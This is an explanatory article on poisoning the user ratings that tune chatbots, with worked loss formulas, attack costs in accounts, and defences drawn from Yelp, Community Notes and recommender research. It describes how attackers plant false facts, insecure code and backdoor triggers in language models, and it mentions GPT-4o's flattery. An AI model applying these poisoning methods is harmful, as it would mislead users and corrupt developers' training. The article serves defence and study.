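r(x, y) = log (probability of y in the model now ÷ probability of y in the reference)

At the start the two models are identical, so r is 0. If the answer becomes ten times as probable, r rises to about 2.3.

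KTO, the method in the main experiments of Hillel and colleagues, turns each rating into a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [r(x, y) − z])

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, and the researchers set it to 0.1. The last term, z, measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have drifted from the reference overall.

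If z is 0, a thumbs-up for an answer whose probability hasn't changed gives a loss of 0.5. Making the answer ten times as probable lowers the loss to about 0.44. After a thumbs-down, the same change would raise it to about 0.56. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. One rating has very little effect, but the effects of a few hundred that favour the same claim can add up.

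DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, has a different loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)])

The loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. It still falls if the preferred answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one a twentieth as probable. An attacker who wants the model to say something in particular may therefore get raters to prefer that answer but do little to make the model say it.

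### An attacker who can only ask and rate

Hillel and colleagues first posted their study in July 2025. Their attacker can't write the model's answers, so he has to get the model to produce the false answer before he can upvote it.

The attack works best when the model gives the false answer about half the time. In a simplified calculation, if the model gives that answer with probability p, the attacker can upvote it in a share p of attempts, and each upvote shifts the model in proportion to 1 − p, the room left for the probability to rise. The product, p × (1 − p), is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that made a true and a false answer about equally likely. They did this without difficulty, getting the false answer 43% of the time from GPT-5 and 47% from the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B, although they did not go on to train GPT-5.

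In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated examples, of which 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback and 200 were poisoned. Some of the poisoned ratings favoured claims about the "wag", an animal the researchers had invented. After training, they asked the model to choose between two statements, one describing the wag as a real animal and one denying that it exists.

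Before training, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. After training, the figure was 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question an ordinary user would ask. The weaker attack therefore left the model about as reliable as random guessing (50%) on this subject, and the stronger one made it choose the false statement more often than not. Its score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so that test did not reveal the change.

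The team also tried to plant false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. The rate at which the model chose the false story rose from 34% to 81%. In a further test, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones still produced a rate of 73%. This is the study's most worrying result, because only about 1% of the ratings were poisoned. But the attack added only 39 percentage points, since the model already chose the false story 34% of the time. Hillel and colleagues consider the result conservative because the attack had to overcome a noisy starting point, but that noise might equally have made the model easier to influence.

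### Open questions

A multiple-choice test shows the model the false claim, but most users just ask what a wag is. The attack did much worse on open factual questions like this, though not on programming tasks.

| Target and training method | Poisoned ratings | False or insecure option chosen | Open-ended answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65% (5% before) | Little or no effect |
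| False financial news, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 81% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| False facts, KTO, preliminary test | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not reported | 16% |
| Insecure code, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The researchers tested sets of up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% poisoned, and the model reverted to what it would have said before when asked open questions about facts. Few attackers could supply half of a company's ratings, but even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of the model's answers repeated the false claims.

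The insecure code skipped the check that a website is the one it claims to be. Zephyr wrote it in 60% of its solutions after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. If so, an attacker is more likely to succeed in changing which software library or brand of shoe a chatbot recommends than in getting it to announce a stock market crash. However, the evidence comes from one coding flaw, so it would be good to see the same test on product recommendations.

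Preference tuning can teach a model facts. When the researchers wrote the training examples themselves, which a real user couldn't do, the model gave the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. But the ratings-only attack teaches the model how to answer the attacker's odd prompts, and this carries over only partly to ordinary questions.

The results under DPO were weak on both tests. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. Still, the DPO results show that the attack doesn't depend entirely on one formula.

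The attacker has to put the claim in the prompt, because a model with no information about wags won't mention them otherwise. Answers that mostly repeat what the user wrote can therefore be a clue to the attack. A company could give less weight to ratings of these answers, though it would lose some honest ratings of summaries and translations. Searching for identical prompts would be less useful, because the attacker can vary the wording without weakening the attack. Using several wordings worked about as well as using one in the multiple-choice tests and slightly better in the open-ended ones.

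### Attackers who write the answers too

Other researchers have studied attackers who can add whole examples to the training data, including the answers. Such attackers are a realistic threat to a company that downloads a public dataset or hires contractors. Someone with only a chatbot account can do less, but these studies give an idea of how models respond to poisoned preferences.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked a system with a reward model, a second model that learns from preference pairs to score answers. Its loss is −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer), so it learns to give preferred answers higher scores. The language model then writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on the picked answers. The researchers repeated this cycle three times.

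Each attack added pairs that favoured answers either praising or criticising one target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of one dataset, built from Reddit users' votes, and 4.6% of another. Six targets, two slants and two datasets made 24 attacks, and 18 succeeded, meaning that the wanted mentions became more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of answers by the end. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the model ended up mentioning the target favourably in at least 95% of its answers, while five of the attempts at criticism reached 3% or less.

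A chatbot that brings up Coca Cola in almost every conversation would soon be taken out of service, so a sensible attacker would choose a less noticeable effect. But the experiment shows how a reward model can amplify poison. In each round, the reward model selects answers that suit the attacker, and the language model learns to write more of them. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of the candidates did. They therefore suggest taking the reward model's training data from a separate or trusted source. A company that trains its reward model on users' clicks does nearly the opposite, unless other reward signals outweigh the clicks.

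Models differ widely in how easily poisoned ratings change their behavior. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, poisoned 3% of the preference pairs in a dataset to make 22 open-weight models mention a brand or political subject whenever a prompt ended with a certain phrase. Averaged over four subjects, the attack raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Size did not reliably protect models, since larger ones were easier to poison in the Qwen-2.5 family but harder in the Yi-1.5 family.

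In a second set of attacks, on 5% of another dataset, Fu and colleagues made models less helpful quite easily but had little success in making them less honest. This fits the finding that false facts are hard to plant. They also compared five training methods, including rDPO, which allows for mistaken ratings but resisted the attack hardly better than ordinary DPO. That makes sense if honest mistakes partly cancel out, while an attacker's false ratings all push the model in the same direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still describes defences against targeted attacks as a gap in the research, and proposes some.

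The most recent result, from October 2026, is less alarming. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned training data that also improves a model's test scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. When they trained models to imitate the poisoned answers directly, the attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. They then tried DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, in which the preferred answer criticised AI without being asked for an opinion. On new prompts about AI, Pythia-2.8B gave such unrequested criticism 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 7%, up from 1% for both.

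The models had learned the preference almost perfectly. In about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, they now gave the critical answer a higher probability than the neutral one, compared with less than 7% before. But they didn't write critical answers very often. Wu and colleagues think this may be because DPO rewards the gap in probability between two answers rather than the probability of the preferred one. They ran each test only once, so some of the difference between the two models may be chance.

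DPO can still be poisoned. Fu and colleagues also used it, and got their 82-point increase with fewer poisoned pairs. Adding a brand name after a fixed phrase is probably easier to learn than volunteering an opinion whenever a topic comes up.

### Does a larger pool of clean ratings help?

Honest ratings give much less protection if an attack needs a fixed number of examples, however large the dataset, than if it needs a certain share of the training data. If it needs a share, a small group of attackers would fail on a large service because honest users far outnumber them, as the people who run the service might reasonably expect.

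The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from training on text rather than ratings. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, to make the models write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

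Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The study didn't use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it supports the result of Hillel and colleagues without confirming it. The experiments by Fu and colleagues don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters. The effect of an attack grew steeply with the share, but the dataset stayed the same size, so the number grew too.

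A simple case helps explain why a fixed number might be enough. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one true and one false. Honest users prefer the true answer in n comparisons, and attackers prefer the false one in m. If training with DPO continues until the loss is as small as possible, then:

new odds of the false answer = old odds × (m ÷ n)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. The odds of the false answer rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, if the attackers cast twice as many votes as the honest users, and fall by the same factor if they cast half as many. Real training stops long before the odds change this much, and a real model's answers on one subject affect its answers on others. But the formula doesn't include votes on other subjects, so under it even a million honest ratings of recipes and cover letters wouldn't reduce the attackers' effect on the answer about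 wags.

Hillel and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way, saying that poisoned examples all push the model in one direction while most clean feedback pushes it in unrelated ones. This suggests that attackers will do best on subjects that few other people rate, just as misleading web pages are more likely to fool AI assistants when there is little else to find. A hundred false ratings might be enough to change what a model says about a small company's product, but on vaccines they would have to compete with thousands of honest ones.

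Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many poisoned pairs would be enough to impose a complete set of behaviour on a simplified model. That number grows in proportion to the clean data. The calculation does not show that fewer pairs would fail, although Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, take it to mean that an attacker needs that many. The minimum that Nika and colleagues derive for DPO does not increase with the amount of clean data.

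The minimum that Yang and colleagues themselves derive is more helpful. They consider an attacker who reverses existing preferences in a simplified DPO model, and show that:

number of reversals ≥ G ÷ 2β

G measures how strongly the clean data would pull a model away from the behaviour the attacker wants, if the model already had it. Clean ratings that contradict the attacker can increase G, while ratings unrelated to his goal add little or nothing. An attacker who wants to change everything about a model therefore faces opposition from the whole dataset, while one who wants to change a single recommendation may face hardly any.

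### Twenty accounts

If a company accepts five ratings from each account, an attacker needs 20 accounts to cast 100 poisoned ratings. Phone verification for all 20 would cost about $5 at the average US price of 26 cents each. The table compares this with what the attacker would need if success depended on the share of ratings that were poisoned.

| Clean ratings in training | Accounts if 100 poisoned ratings are enough | Accounts if the attack needs 1 poisoned rating per 100 clean ones |
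|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 million | 20 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 20 | 200,000 |

Only the first row comes from an experiment with ratings, and that experiment measured a choice between two headlines. The insecure code took 200 poisoned ratings, or 40 accounts. Getting false facts into 16% of open-ended answers took 5,000 poisoned ratings, or 1,000 accounts, and nobody knows whether this would still work if there were many more clean ratings.

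The 100 ratings also have to reach the training run. A company with 100 million ratings may well train on a small sample of them. If it picks one in a thousand at random, the attacker has to submit about 100,000 ratings to get 100 into the sample, which takes 20,000 accounts. Random sampling therefore makes the size of the clean pool matter again. Selecting unusual or strongly worded feedback protects the company much less, because an attacker can try to write feedback that fits that description.

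Limiting each account to one rating per training run would raise the number of accounts an attacker needs from 20 to 100, which would still be cheap to obtain. A limit for each subject would work better, because the attacker's ratings are weighed against other ratings on the same subject. If the company noticed that nearly all its ratings on some product came from a few dozen accounts, it could leave those ratings out and lose very little. But it is hard to tell which prompts are about the same subject when the attacker can word each one differently.

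### Commercial models

None of these studies reports a confirmed case in which false ratings changed a commercial model. Hillel and colleagues experimented on open-weight models and contacted the major providers about the weakness. Souly and colleagues poisoned a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they used a service that lets customers train their own version, and they wrote the training examples themselves. The best-known case of user feedback making a chatbot worse is the OpenAI update that made GPT‑4o flatter users, which happened without any attackers.

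Some user feedback rewards bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user got a chatbot past its safety rules and then responded positively to the harmful answer. The user may only have been pleased to get what they wanted, but a company that trained on the exchange would still be teaching its model to give harmful answers.

An attack is probably harder in commercial training than in the experiments. Companies can filter ratings, combine them with other reward signals and test the result before release. They also keep training their models. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the planted behaviour slowly weakened, so an attacker might have to keep voting to maintain the change. Companies have models far larger than 7 billion weights, but the experiments give no clear reason to expect size to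 protect them.

A company can test how vulnerable it is before an attack happens. It could add a known number of false ratings about an invented product to a copy of its training data, run its normal filters and training, and ask the resulting model about the product. By repeating this with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 false ratings, it could estimate how many accounts an attacker would need, and so how much an attack would cost.

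## Deciding whose feedback counts

A few dozen accounts can change a model only if the company counts their votes as much as everyone else's. Contribution limits like Gmail's set the same maximum for every account. A company could instead estimate how much each person's feedback is worth. People who run or study review sites, recommendation systems and crowdsourced fact-checking have worked on this problem for about twenty years.

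### Fake reviews on Yelp

Yelp, a website where customers review local businesses, filters out suspicious reviews. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used the filtered restaurant reviews as a rough measure of fraud. The filter had caught about 16% of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest, in both directions.

Some of the filtered reviews were probably honest, and the filter must have missed some fakes, so 16% is not the true rate of fraud. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that a Yelp sting had caught asking for fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

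Restaurants were more likely to cheat if they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. The effect of a fake review on the average rating helps explain this. One fake five-star review raises a three-star average by 0.4 if the restaurant has four other reviews, but by less than 0.01 if it has 400. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less. Restaurants with more competition received more unfavourable fake reviews, presumably from rivals.

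A chatbot company could use these findings to decide which ratings to check first. Products with few ratings and close competitors are probably the most tempting targets.

### What one early vote can do

A false vote can also influence honest voters who see it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a social news site by giving randomly chosen comments an early up-vote or down-vote. The up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the comments' final scores by 25%. Early down-votes had no clear lasting effect. According to Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, some users corrected the down-votes while others added their own, and the two reactions cancelled out.

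The early votes attracted attention, so more people voted. But Taylor and his colleagues found little evidence that an up-vote drew more positive voters. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

Early manipulation is hard to undo. If a site later finds and deletes a false vote, the honest votes that followed it remain. They come from real people with good records, so a filter for suspicious accounts would not remove them.

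Chatbot companies mostly avoid this problem because users can't see how others rated an answer, which is a good reason to keep ratings hidden. A weaker form of the problem could still arise if a company updates its model every few hours. The first votes would affect which answers the updated model writes, and later users can rate only the answers they get.

### Influence earned through past accuracy

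One way to weigh feedback is to give people more influence once their ratings have proved useful. In 2008, Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarised an algorithm of this kind, intended for sites that recommend films, books or articles. On the news site Digg, one of these, people could already pay to have their articles rated highly.

Suppose the system is predicting how much Alice will like a film. Bob rates the film, and the prediction for Alice changes. If Alice later rates the film herself, the system can check whether Bob's rating moved the prediction towards her opinion or away from it. Bob gains credit in the first case and loses it in the second. His credit limits how much damage his next rating can do:

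greatest harm allowed on the next item = net help so far + c ÷ n

If the system must withstand n fake accounts and tolerate at most c in total damage from them, each account starts with an allowance of c ÷ n. An account can never do more net harm than that, so n accounts together can do no more than c. This limit holds however many honest raters there are. Raters also have no reason to lie, because they gain the most influence by making the system's predictions as accurate as possible.

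This protection also means that the system largely ignores honest newcomers' ratings at first. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each newcomer grows at most in proportion to log(n ÷ c). A simplified example shows where the logarithm comes from. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.001. If every good rating doubles the allowance, it reaches 1 after about ten ratings. Protecting against a million fake accounts, a thousand times as many, would only double the wait to about twenty ratings.

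They also proved that any other algorithm with the same guarantee must lose an amount of genuine feedback of the same order. Some attackers will rate at random, and it takes many ratings to distinguish a knowledgeable person from a lucky guesser. Until the system has enough ratings to do so, it has to limit the influence of both. A system therefore can't withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts unless it ignores everyone.

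A company could choose n based on the price of accounts. At 26 cents per phone verification, an attacker with $1,000 could verify about 3,800 accounts, so protecting against 10,000 accounts would leave some margin.

This method is difficult to apply to a chatbot. The film-rating system learns who is reliable by comparing one user's rating with another's later opinion of the same film, but a chatbot's answer often goes to only one person. The company would need some other check, such as a program's test results or a sample of answers that its staff have rated.

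The limit also applies to net damage across all items. Someone could gain influence by rating hundreds of recipes honestly, then use it to promote one brand of saucepan. By the system's measure, they would have done more good than harm, even though the promotion could hurt competing brands. A company could reduce this problem by setting separate limits for different subjects, but honest people would then have to prove themselves in each one.

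### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it gets support from people who tend to disagree about other notes. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar programmes.

An early version, then called Birdwatch, simply required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". A large group with one point of view could meet that requirement without anyone else's support. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with a formula that predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

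predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The predicted rating goes up if they have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness after accounting for these other factors. X generally shows the note if i_n is above 0.40.

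The algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings alone. It finds the numbers that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The resulting scale usually corresponds to political orientation.

An example shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose 100 raters at −0.5 on the scale call a note helpful and 10 raters at +0.5 call it unhelpful. About 91% of the votes are "helpful", so the note would have passed the old test. With the raters' positions fixed, the new algorithm in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, from 1 on one side to 0 on the other, and takes its height in the middle, which is 0.5. It then subtracts μ and the raters' leniency, both about 0.17 on average. That leaves a score of 0.16, well below 0.40. If all 110 raters had called the note helpful, the line would have been flat and the score 0.66. (The penalty for large values changes these figures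 somewhat, but not which note passes.)

In surveys, people with different political affiliations found the notes chosen this way more helpful than those chosen by the 84% rule. Twitter users who saw the notes were also less likely to share the posts they were attached to. So this method improved on a simple vote, at least before anyone had seriously tried to manipulate it.

### Faking a consensus

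An attacker can pretend to hold several points of view. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, four of whom worked on Community Notes at the time, tested this on X's public data. Each simulated account first rated 100 existing notes as someone with a certain viewpoint would. To choose the votes, the researchers trained a small model to predict a note's score and viewpoint from its text. The 100 accounts ended up spread across the viewpoint scale from about −0.4 to 0.4.

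The accounts could then all support the same note, and their agreement would look like a consensus between opposing sides. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, fewer than ten added ratings could push 10.7% past the threshold. That figure is for attackers who can occupy any position from −1 to 1, and it falls to 7.0% for the range the simulated accounts reached. Very unpopular notes, those with scores below −0.05, could not pass with so few added ratings.

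Selvam and colleagues estimated that ten accounts would cost $30 a month in mobile plans and that casting ten votes would cost another 50 cents. X accepts only phone numbers from trusted carriers, so the cheapest verifications might not work.

A vote of "not helpful" can occasionally raise a note's score in a system like Community Notes. The system places raters on a scale of viewpoints, fits a line to their ratings, and bases the note's score on the line's height at the middle of the scale. If all the existing raters are near −0.5 and like the note, a hostile rating from someone at −1 makes the line steeper, which raises its height at 0 and therefore the score. An attacker would rarely need this trick, but it shows that a complicated rule can respond to votes in unexpected ways.

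These results apply to the main formula, and X has other defences. It looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The four-rating requirement hardly affects the attack, because the fake accounts already come from both sides. The other two defences should work better against an attacker who reuses the same accounts.

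Selvam and colleagues added another defence, which X has deployed. X asks some contributors to rate a note, while others come across it or look for it themselves. X now recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it asked for, and doesn't show the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten of them chosen, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000.

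The most useful idea for chatbot companies may be to ask randomly chosen users to rate an answer, then compare those ratings with the thumbs-up clicks that people volunteer. An attacker who controls 1% of the accounts would supply only about 1% of the requested ratings, no matter how many unrequested votes they cast.

It is harder to see how a chatbot company would use the rule about opposing viewpoints. Many people would have to rate the same answers, and the company would need to know which disagreements matter. The rule would also do nothing about flattery, which people on both sides of politics enjoy, so a version of GPT‑4o that praised everyone's ideas might have scored very well.

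### Blocking a note

People can also attack Community Notes by voting against good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Because they had decided in advance how helpful each note was, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

When about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, no helpful notes appeared, and these raters didn't need to coordinate. Hostile raters who opposed only notes with a particular slant had to make up about 20% of all raters to block every one of them, and notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their own views, as few as 5% hostile raters could be enough to block most of the targeted notes.

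The algorithm includes a filter that removes people unless at least two thirds of their ratings agree with the final decisions about the notes. This worked while there were few hostile raters. But once they made up around 12% of raters, they began to change the decisions themselves, so they no longer counted as outliers under the filter. Any system that scores people by whether they agree with the majority can fail in this way.

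Blocking everything would take far more accounts than promoting one note. The real programme had about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, so 12% would be about 138,000 raters. At $3 a month each, that many fake accounts would cost over $400,000 a month. But the hostile raters in Truong and colleagues' simulations could also be real partisans who vote without pay, and the simulations do not show how many such people X has.

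Even without hostile raters, the Community Notes algorithm usually failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. Some of the strictness that makes it hard to manipulate also keeps helpful notes from appearing.

### Trust scored per user

A company may be able to judge people's feedback without waiting for others to rate the same thing. In an early test of this idea, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a team at Meta trained a classifier to label messages in a conversation as safe or unsafe, using labels from simulated users. Some of these users were honest and others were what the team called trolls.

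Each user supplied about ten messages. The training set had only 200 messages, to make the task hard enough to show differences between the methods. The researchers measured the error rate on 1,000 other messages, 900 of them safe, and gave the safe and unsafe groups equal weight.

The classifier's error rate was 4% when all users were honest and 31% when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. The researchers tried several ways of removing bad data.

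Filtering by example compares each label with a prediction. The researchers divided the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They removed any message whose label differed from the prediction. This cut the error rate to 19%.

Filtering by user removes everything from a person whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. It lowered the error rate only to 23%, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. The best method removed all data from the worst users and then the suspicious messages from everyone else, which brought the error rate to 12%. Even perfect removal of the false labels would have given 8%, because it would have left less data to learn from.

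| What the hostile half of users did | No filter | By example | By user | By user and example | Trust score | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed most labels on ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Reversed most labels on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
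| Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Supplied only disguised unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |
| No hostile users | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

The trust score in the table combines the evidence about a message with the evidence about its author:

trust score = α × score of this example + (1 − α) × average score of the user's other examples

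A message's score is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose. If α is 0.5, a message that scores 0.9 from a user whose other messages average 0.3 gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.7, the filter would remove the message even though its own score is above the cut-off. If α is 1, the user's history makes no difference, and if α is 0, only the history counts.

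In the reverse case, a message scored 0.3 from someone whose other messages average 0.9 also gets 0.6. A trusted person can therefore give some surprising feedback without having it discarded, as long as the cut-off is below 0.6.

No method beat ordinary training, and most did worse, against the users who supplied only disguised unsafe messages, such as insults without swear words, and marked them all as safe. These filters depend on a classifier's predictions, and the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from, so it was likely to label them safe too. The same could happen with a false claim about an obscure product if only attackers rate answers about it.

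A user's history on other subjects could help in that situation, but an attacker can build up a good history first. If he casts 50 honest votes from each account before the false ones, they cost $2.50 per account at the 5 cents per vote that Selvam and colleagues assumed, nearly ten times the price of a US phone verification. So scoring users could make attacks considerably more expensive even without detecting them, unless software cast the votes. An account that votes only once has no history to score, so a company would have to decide whether to trust it at all.

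### The check on BlenderBot 3

The Meta team also tried its approach on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had made available to adults in the United States. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the company planned to retrain the chatbot on users' conversations in large batches and needed methods that could cope with hostile users.

Crowdworkers had judged 31% of the human messages in a set of these conversations to be poor, and 42% of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 527 messages from 81 conversations was a good response, and the majority view was used. The researchers compared two ways of finding the bad messages. One used only an existing safety classifier's score for each message, while the other also used the average score of the same person's other messages.

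Including the person's other messages improved results at several settings of α. This supports the main idea that people who write one bad message are more likely to write another.

But the test was small, and detecting false ratings would be harder in one respect. The classifier examined users' own messages, where rudeness was visible, but someone who politely gives a thumbs-up to a false answer leaves no such evidence. The researchers also didn't retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered conversations, so the test shows that the method found more bad messages, but not that it produced a better chatbot.

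### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Public rankings of chatbots face similar problems. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes. In principle, the random choice of models should make it hard to vote for a particular one.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examined two ways an attacker could recognise a target model's anonymous answers: using a classifier or detecting a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The attacker could then vote for the model whenever it appeared. But with more than 190 models on the site, the target took part in only about 1% of comparisons, so casting 1,000 votes for it would require about 100,000 comparisons.

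In the more efficient method, the attacker also uses comparisons that don't include the target model. Chatbot Arena's rankings used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each game takes points from the loser. If the target's closest rival loses to a third model, the rival's rating falls and the target may overtake it. In experiments with about 1.7 million past votes, adding a few hundred votes, less than 0.06% of the total, was enough to improve a model's position.

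*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reached a similar figure of about 1,000 votes in an offline copy of the site without bot protection. Its researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences, including logins and CAPTCHAs. CAPTCHAs may not add much by themselves, because paying people to solve them is cheap. Logins are probably more useful because they let the site limit each person's votes and compare accounts' behaviour.

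Neither attack took place on the real leaderboard. The results still matter for any company that wants to protect itself by choosing at random who rates what. On Community Notes, random assignment makes an attack much harder because the attacker needs votes on one particular note. On the leaderboard, a vote about one pair of models also affected the positions of others, so an attacker could use whatever comparisons he got. Training a language model may fall somewhere in between, as ratings of one answer can change how the model answers other questions.

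### Newer ways to learn from unreliable ratings

Some training methods allow for false ratings without trying to identify who gave them. One is rDPO, the variant of DPO that hardly reduced the effect of poisoning in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. It assumes that some fixed share of the votes, ε, are the wrong way round, and adjusts the loss accordingly:

adjusted loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the vote as given − ε × loss for the opposite vote] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

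If ε, the assumed rate of false votes, is 0.1, the vote as given gets a weight of 1.125 and the opposite vote a weight of −0.125. This corrects for votes that are wrong at random, but an attacker can concentrate false votes on one subject. If he casts 100 of the 110 votes about a certain product, 91% of the votes about that product are false, even if the rate for the whole dataset is close to zero. A single value of ε can't correct both the votes about that product and the votes in the rest of the dataset.

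It would be better to estimate how reliable each rater is. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, did this for notes rather than language models. They changed one term of the Community Notes formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + (ρ_u × i_n) + (f_u × f_n)

The new number, ρ_u, measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of the notes after the algorithm adjusts for viewpoint and leniency. The ordinary formula treats it as 1 for everyone. Under the new formula, a person with a value near 0 has almost no influence on a note's score, and someone with a high value has more influence than usual.

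Community Notes gives newcomers too much influence. When the algorithm knows little about someone, it places them near the middle of the viewpoint scale and so treats them as a neutral judge, whose opinion affects a note's score the most. Resnick and Sami's system, by contrast, gives newcomers very little influence.

Goyal and colleagues tested their formula on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer of them to be as accurate as the ordinary formula. When they added simulated groups of raters who attacked notes from the other side, its scores changed much less than the ordinary formula's.

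There was no independent record of which notes were good, so "accurate" here means close to the score a note would eventually get from many ratings. The theoretical argument that the method resists attacks covers only simple ones. Someone who rated other notes carefully for a while would presumably get a high ρ_u and could then misuse it. The method seems worth trying on chatbot ratings, but it needs many people to rate the same answers, and currently they don't.

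### Unusual but honest users

All these methods could exclude feedback from sincere users whose responses are unusual. The Meta experiment is somewhat reassuring, because with no trolls among the users, filtering by example or by both user and example raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%, and the trust score didn't raise it at all. However, the messages had agreed labels, so honest users rarely had a reason to disagree with the others.

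Matters of taste are harder. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users want blunt criticism of their writing, and a model trained on everyone's votes gives their thumbs-up votes a probability, and therefore a score, of about 0.1. Including these users' other votes on criticism doesn't help, because those are just as unusual. The trust score stays at about 0.1 whatever the value of α, and the filter removes all of these votes. It can't distinguish these users from a group of attackers who consistently promote an unpopular answer.

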